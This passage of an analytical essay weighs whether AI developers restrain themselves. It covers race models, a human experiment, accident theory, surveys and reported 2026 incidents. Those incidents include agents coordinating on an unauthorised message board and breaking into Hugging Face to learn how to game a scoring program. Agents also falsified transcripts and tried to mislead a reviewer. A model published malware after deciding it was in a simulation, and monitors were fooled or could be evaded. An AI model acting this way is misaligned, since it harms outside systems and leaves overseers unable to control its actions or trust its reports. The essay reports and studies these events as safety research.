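Invented numbers can illustrate his argument. Two rivals can each deploy an AI that is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that does 500 in damage to each of them. The expected value of going first is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −30. The expected value of letting the rival go first is −0.2 × 500, or −100. Both expect to lose by deploying, but they expect to lose more if the rival deploys first, so both rush to be first. If the catastrophe does 1,000 in damage instead, the two figures become −130 and −200, but the gap is still 70, so the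 incentive to go first is unchanged.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss while the rivals' incentive to hurry stays the same.

However, the follower's −100 assumes that the other side deploys anyway. If neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan acknowledges this when he compares his work with that of Abraham and colleagues, who consider rivals that can still choose whether to start racing. He treats a race as already under way and the opponent's acceleration as the default. His result is the case where *p* equals *r*, worked out for a race over timing. Because it assumes that development is inevitable, it can't be evidence for that claim.

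The catastrophe also stops cancelling out when the rivals carry unequal risks. If the developer in the example puts the chance of disaster at 30% for its rival's system and 20% for its own, following is worth −150 and the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 120. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has more reason to hurry the more it fears the outcome, which is nearly the reverse of the restraint claim. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google.

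A developer that thought itself the more dangerous of the two would respond in the opposite way, though few founders describe their own company as the careless one. With the risks swapped and a catastrophe valued at −1,000, going first would be worth −240 and following −200, so the developer would stay out.

### An experiment with paired players

Nearly all of this is theory about rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player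 in front at the end won 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

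Fernández Domingos and Han looked for another explanation and found that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only narrowly in that one.

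This fits the idea that people respond more to a rival than to the size of a danger, but supports it only weakly. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Most importantly for Grace's argument, reckless players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment didn't test what people do when one side's mistake destroys both.

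### What would make restraint worthwhile

If competition prevents restraint, changing the terms of the competition should help. In Polborn's model, rivals end up with equally loose restrictions, so each has the same chance of winning as it would if they all tightened them equally. A binding agreement to tighten would therefore lower the risk without reducing anyone's chance of winning, and even the rival most eager to win should want to sign. However, each rival could then gain by breaking the agreement.

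Verification is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends on what the rivals learn. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowing about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. Tan thinks that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind, but that a laggard who learned that the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Monitoring is more useful when it shows that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, because each side in a trust dilemma needs to know that.

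Liability would make the developer bear a cost that its rival doesn't. Nobody can sue after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his model, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could deposit that much for an extinction, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments, and the rule could work for disasters that people survive.

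Governments could also reduce what the winner gains. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of the AI's value would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two sides combined. An even split would remove the advantage of going first. But a country that expected superintelligence to bring it military dominance would have little reason to keep its promise to share after winning, and the loser would have no way to enforce it.

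### Reasons outside the models

Musk entered the race partly because of competition and partly because he wanted to be involved. In June 2025 remarks quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. His fear slowed him down for a while, but then he decided that AI was coming anyway and that he could be either a spectator or a participant. He said he would "rather be a participant."

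In terms of the small model, Musk thinks that *p* is close to *r*, and he values taking part apart from any money. He thinks AI will probably turn out well, but added that even if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who feels this way gains something even if AI ends in disaster. The model rules this out by counting a catastrophe as worth nothing.

Larry Page's reported view departs further from the model. In the account of his quarrel with Musk that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page expected that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. This account of a private argument is second-hand, and Page may have put his position more carefully elsewhere. Richard Sutton, whose view is known first-hand, said it was arrogant to think that the human form should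 last forever, since other forms of life came before it and humans succeeded them.

Values like these make a large difference in the small model. If a developer values a world taken over by AI half as much as the world it would have by staying out, the risk it will accept when nobody else would build rises from 16.7% to 28.6%. If it values the two worlds equally, it will build at any risk short of certainty, even with no rivals. Agreements, monitoring and deposits might still restrain such a developer, but better evidence of the danger would not.

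## Have developers kept the danger under control so far?

Frontier AI developers have spent several years trying to control the systems they build, and by late 2026 outsiders could examine their record. Researchers who study hazardous technology have argued since the 1980s about how much such a record can prove.

### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He meant systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads quickly to the next, so people have little time to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control room light suggested it had closed. The operators misread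 the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

Perrow thought engineers could never list every such combination of faults in advance. Adding safety devices might not help, because each device is one more part that can fail. In 1966 a metal plate added for safety came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

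Perrow's claim is weaker than the claim that superintelligence is an unavoidable danger. He meant that a serious accident will happen if people run such a system for long enough, possibly after many years without one. But he drew a similar conclusion about what to do, and recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers do dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. In these high-reliability organisations, leaders put safety ahead of output, several people check the same thing, and staff can report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. On a flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

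Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support high-reliability theory, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the linked alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove out to the runway and stopped them. A follower of Perrow would point out that the false signal came from a safety device, while a critic would point out that the driver stopped the planes in time.

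Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will keep happening even at careful AI companies, because faults will combine in ways nobody foresaw. High-reliability theory predicts that most accidents will happen because companies skipped precautions they knew about, and that accidents will become rarer at companies that learn from them. The theory doesn't guarantee that AI developers will learn. A carrier crew repeats the same manoeuvre thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while a frontier developer replaces its most dangerous equipment every few months.

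### Evidence that developers are learning

The automated audits that Leike relies on in *Alignment is not solved* recorded a large fall in misbehaviour over 2025. He writes that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, and that Anthropic removed most of this deception before releasing the model. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, notes that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, though xAI did not. He thinks competition helped, because companies rushing to release models need better tools for finding faults in them. This is a fair reply to the theoretical models in which competition only weakens precautions, but it is more convincing for faults that customers notice than for rare ones that appear in unusual conditions.

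Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems can do some of the work of correcting misbehaviour in AI models. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, cheating on tasks, seeking power and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

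The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's result and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, which stopped the agents from neglecting a difficult test. The researchers also kept one further test hidden from them.

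On the hidden test, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Methods the agents developed on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the best automated method took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

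The experiment closest to a frontier developer's own work used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for so little work, although the early version had already had some alignment training.

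The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection and that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the tests.

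People also already knew how to measure all ten problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves work that nobody can reliably judge. Even AIs that did this research honestly could make errors that neither they nor the people checking them would notice, leaving the developer confident in a system it had failed to align. Leike accepts part of this argument and says his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year.

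### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the best-documented failure, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident LeCun blamed on leaky sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other.

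OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score their work. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. OpenAI's version of it didn't make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing.

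Much of this fits Perrow's theory. The agents used a shared service for installing software both as a message board and to reach the internet. In early July their activity broke the service. Staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the message board, but by 8 July the agents had created another one. Within three more days they were inside Hugging Face. Under Perrow's theory, we would expect a useful component to become an escape route, and a repair to fix the visible fault but miss the underlying one.

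Other parts of the story look like lapses that a more careful organisation would have avoided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July breakdown didn't know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this test.

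OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both claims support the view that known precautions would have been enough. But the claim about the monitor may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

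The agents' ethical objections offered little protection. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that their AI assistants misled them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. If developers rely on AI systems to investigate AI accidents, they may learn less from each accident than an aircraft carrier's crew would.

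### The breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. In six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the company or its testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

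Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but withdrew that reading in September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model generally kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company had also found a fourth breach, from January, which it had missed for about seven months. The office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the other three.

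These breaches weaken the evidence from the audits. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The fall in scores over 2025 was a real improvement, but therefore narrower than it seemed. When Anthropic did build a test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

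Anthropic has some evidence that flawed training tasks can make a model behave dangerously. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed it to cheat. In simulations, the model then attacked outside computers and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training didn't behave as badly, and neither did several of the models that Anthropic sells. If flawed tasks cause much of the harm, developers know what to fix. But by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and when it stopped to check, it found problems in more than 10% of them.

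Monitors could catch some of the misbehaviour that training doesn't remove, but they have weaknesses too. Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and they missed it because the model's reasoning convinced them that the internet was simulated. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

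A simpler lapse involved the filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. Over the next eleven months, the company ran 133 million contractor conversations with the filters off, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Theories of complex systems aren't needed to explain this failure, because the safeguard was switched off. High-reliability theory does apply, and it counts against the company, since a second person checking the filters could have found the gap in days.

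### Whether they stopped when their tests told them to

Both companies halted some of their work in 2026, usually for a few weeks.

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was learning to cheat | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks | Too many flawed tasks to check | About a month |
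| July to August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training of unreleased models | The breaches | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face intrusion and concern about Astra's abilities | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |

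OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report in September. This comes closest to what LeCun predicts, since a developer found a product unsafe and kept it from the public. But OpenAI had already built the model, and the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares fear doesn't depend on a public release. The Hugging Face intrusion mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

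Anthropic's changes in February and April also came after its own checks. The later pauses came after accidents, and Anthropic began looking for its breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause.

The pauses are still evidence that companies can show some restraint despite competition. OpenAI said that its response had caused significant cost and delays, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold after the August pause ended. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. But a two-week pause is unlikely to make a company lose its competitive position, so these cases don't show what either company would do if safety required a two-year delay.

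Anthropic weakened its written promises over the same period. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Grace's reasoning explains the change well, because stopping removes little danger if a rival carries on. But developers are under the most pressure to cut corners in a close race, and the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause then.

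A safety framework can also fail to restrain a developer if the developer decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's framework is an early warning for the point at which AI greatly speeds up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration"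 appeared to have been crossed.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR thought the risk was low, so Anthropic wasn't ignoring an obvious danger. But the episode suggests that a model can pass a warning threshold before the developer and outside reviewers agree on where that threshold is.

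### How each side reads the record

Nobody has tested a superintelligence, so the record can't settle whether the danger of building one is unavoidable. Even for weaker systems, the absence of a catastrophe proves little. If each of ten generations of models had carried an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all ten without one would still be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Accidents that people survive are much more informative, because there are more of them and investigators can study what went wrong.

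Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lacks most of the material that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers go faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but it relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Both companies have published embarrassing findings, which makes their accounts more believable, but outsiders can't count the incidents that the companies haven't found or disclosed.

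Rinehart's optimistic reading draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* that people usually learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, the audits, the repairs and even the intrusions are part of this learning, and stopping would mean giving up the knowledge needed to manage the next danger. Rinehart published his article in April 2026, before the intrusions came to light, and warned in it that the improvement might not continue in much more capable systems. Wildavsky's approach also assumes that society can recover from each mistake, which Yudkowsky denies for superintelligence because he argues there will be only one attempt.

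Pessimists can point to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents sought passwords, access and allies although their developer had set them only a test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such behaviour from almost any system with a difficult goal. The incident supports their claim that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but not their claim that the outcome would be fatal. The agents were chasing test scores, coordinated clumsily and left records that people could read afterwards. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose only from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

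Optimists and pessimists disagree about the repairs too. OpenAI strengthened its test environments after July, but in September a research model still found a way onto the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents discovered unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and communicate when they shouldn't have been able to. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a largely offline setting for training and testing its models. To an optimist, the developer is finding flaws before they cause harm, as a high-reliability organisation should. Pessimists are troubled that the flaws were still there after a summer of repairs, and that the next agents to look for them will be more capable.

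## Do people who see the danger stop building?

In 2026 frontier developers paused some of their work for a few weeks at a time and then resumed it. But the restraint claim also covers individuals, who can resign, turn down a job or never apply for one. In its loose form, the claim is that anyone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic refuses to build it, which is plainly false. The strict form limits the claim to people who think catastrophe is unavoidable. This is harder to test, because hardly anyone who builds advanced AI says that it is.

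### What AI researchers believe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it emailed 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. One version of the main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high probabilities.

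In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people and about 10% (2,052) replied, of whom 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the main question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

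The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The answers also predate the 2026 break-ins, which may have changed some minds.

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. In a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers are three times as likely to reply. If that were true of the later survey, the 51% would fall to about 26% of everyone invited. Self-selection can have large effects. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before it began.

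Even 26% would be far more than the loose form of the restraint claim allows. All these people had published AI research in the year before AI Impacts wrote to them. But most weren't building anything like a superintelligence, and someone building AI to read medical scans may reasonably think the danger comes from other people's projects. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few frontier company staff, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. It also can't reach people who gave up AI research out of fear and stopped publishing.

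Respondents did answer a question about another kind of restraint, the pace of AI development worldwide. For the next five years, 34% said a faster pace would make them most optimistic, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more and still didn't choose a slower pace. That is striking, because a worldwide slowdown would not have put them at a disadvantage to rivals. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That poll was too small and too different in method to establish a trend.

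One reason for these answers may be that experts expect precautions to work. In late 2025, 272 of them rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They considered catastrophes far smaller than extinction, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing one if everyone carried on as usual, but only five if people took practical precautions. Another reason may be that researchers usually worry about other things, even if they give extinction a 10% chance when asked. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

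### Whether the worried people are the ones who build

LeCun has called it a "simple fact" that people who are terrified of general AI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the remark and responds with counterexamples. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, both fear advanced AI, and so do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These are important exceptions, but LeCun said "rarely", and a few examples can't establish how common such people are.

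*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a rough comparison between groups. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
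|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The survey gives LeCun some support, since people in industry were the most likely to think that others exaggerate the risks. But the industry group had at most 18 people and the safety group at most 10, mostly from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Safety researchers are also bound to look more worried, because worry is a common reason for choosing that job.

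Most industry respondents doubted that existing methods would lead to general AI, which suggests a further problem for LeCun. An engineer who thinks general AI is distant can be calm about today's models without believing that general AI would be safe. LeCun needs evidence about people who think they are building it, and most of them work at a handful of companies that Field's survey barely reached.

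Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If he is right, LeCun's simple fact is nearly the reverse of the truth at frontier developers. Marks was giving his impression rather than a count, though he was well placed to judge.

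Field also tested how well people knew the ideas behind the worry, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for Yudkowsky and Soares's point that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek resources and avoid being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew more about it were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, or keeping control of systems more capable than the people checking them. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

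Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety, and his own experiment gives some reason to take this second explanation seriously. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that never mentioned extinction. None of them clearly changed people's minds. Only 87 people reached this stage, so he could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading shouldn't be expected to do what years of study might.

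Still, the survey is some evidence against the recognition claim, because many people skilled enough at machine learning to publish at a leading conference hadn't encountered the main reasons to fear what they might one day build.

### What the builders say

Leaders of frontier AI companies are building advanced AI despite knowing its dangers. Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence before he co-founded OpenAI, and Legg and Dario Amodei have kept building although their own estimates of the risk reach 50% and 25%, respectively. In May 2023, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, also signed it, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

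Some researchers give higher figures than their leaders do. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

If the report is accurate, Williams's case is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who see the danger refrain from building. He expects his own field to kill everyone soon unless something changes, yet he works at one of the leading companies. He seems to think that governments or companies acting together could prevent the disaster, so he doesn't regard it as unavoidable. But he doesn't claim that a careful developer can prevent it alone, which is what Amodei needs to believe.

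Anthropic has repeated its warnings to investors. The prospectus for its planned share sale devotes 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. This is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it sounds, because American companies have to tell investors about serious risks and shareholders can sue over omitted ones, so lawyers have every reason to include remote risks. But the prospectus makes it difficult for anyone at Anthropic to say later that the company hadn't considered the danger.

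Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity could lose control of it. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that he also urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. This is unusual for someone in his position, because most builders use inevitability as their excuse. But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. Wang did say he strongly believes a good outcome is possible if the whole industry changes course. Like Amodei, he can therefore warn about the danger and keep building without contradicting the strict form of the restraint claim.

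People with the most extreme estimates behave roughly as the restraint claim predicts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. LeCun builds AI, and the other two campaign against building superintelligence. No leader of a frontier company has publicly given a figure near 100%. This fits the strict form of the claim but is weak evidence for it, because Yampolskiy has spent his career at a university, and a chief executive who privately thought disaster certain would have strong reasons not to say so.

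### Six people who left

Resignations are better evidence than statements because they usually cost the person something. The best-known ones had quite different causes.

| Person | Work | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural network research | Google, May 2023 | To speak openly about the dangers of AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecasting and policy | OpenAI, April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached general AI |
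| Jan Leike | Alignment | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards | Anthropic, February 2026 | The world was in "peril" from several crises, of which AI was one |
| Alex Turner | Alignment | Google DeepMind, mid-2026 | Google's deal with the Pentagon |
| Jacob Coxon | Training new models | Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence |

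Turner's departure shows why people's reasons for leaving matter. He worked at Google for more than two years and says his day job was thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone, but he left over the company's deal with the Pentagon. He thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV reports that he had rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes both uses, except for weapons with appropriate human oversight.

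Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned, so he was objecting to OpenAI, not to building advanced AI. Hinton was 75 and said he was also ready to retire. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, which applies the inevitability argument to his whole career.

Kokotajlo's sincerity is hard to doubt, because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. But he, Leike, Sharma and Turner had been working on safety or policy, not on making models more capable, so their departures are little evidence of whether people who fear AI refuse to build it. When a safety researcher resigns, the company goes on building with one fewer person looking for faults. Someone who fears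 AI may therefore have better reason to stay in such a job than to leave it.

Coxon's resignation comes closest to supporting the claim that people who see the danger stop building. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he wrote that his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people soften this in public but admit their fear in private. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

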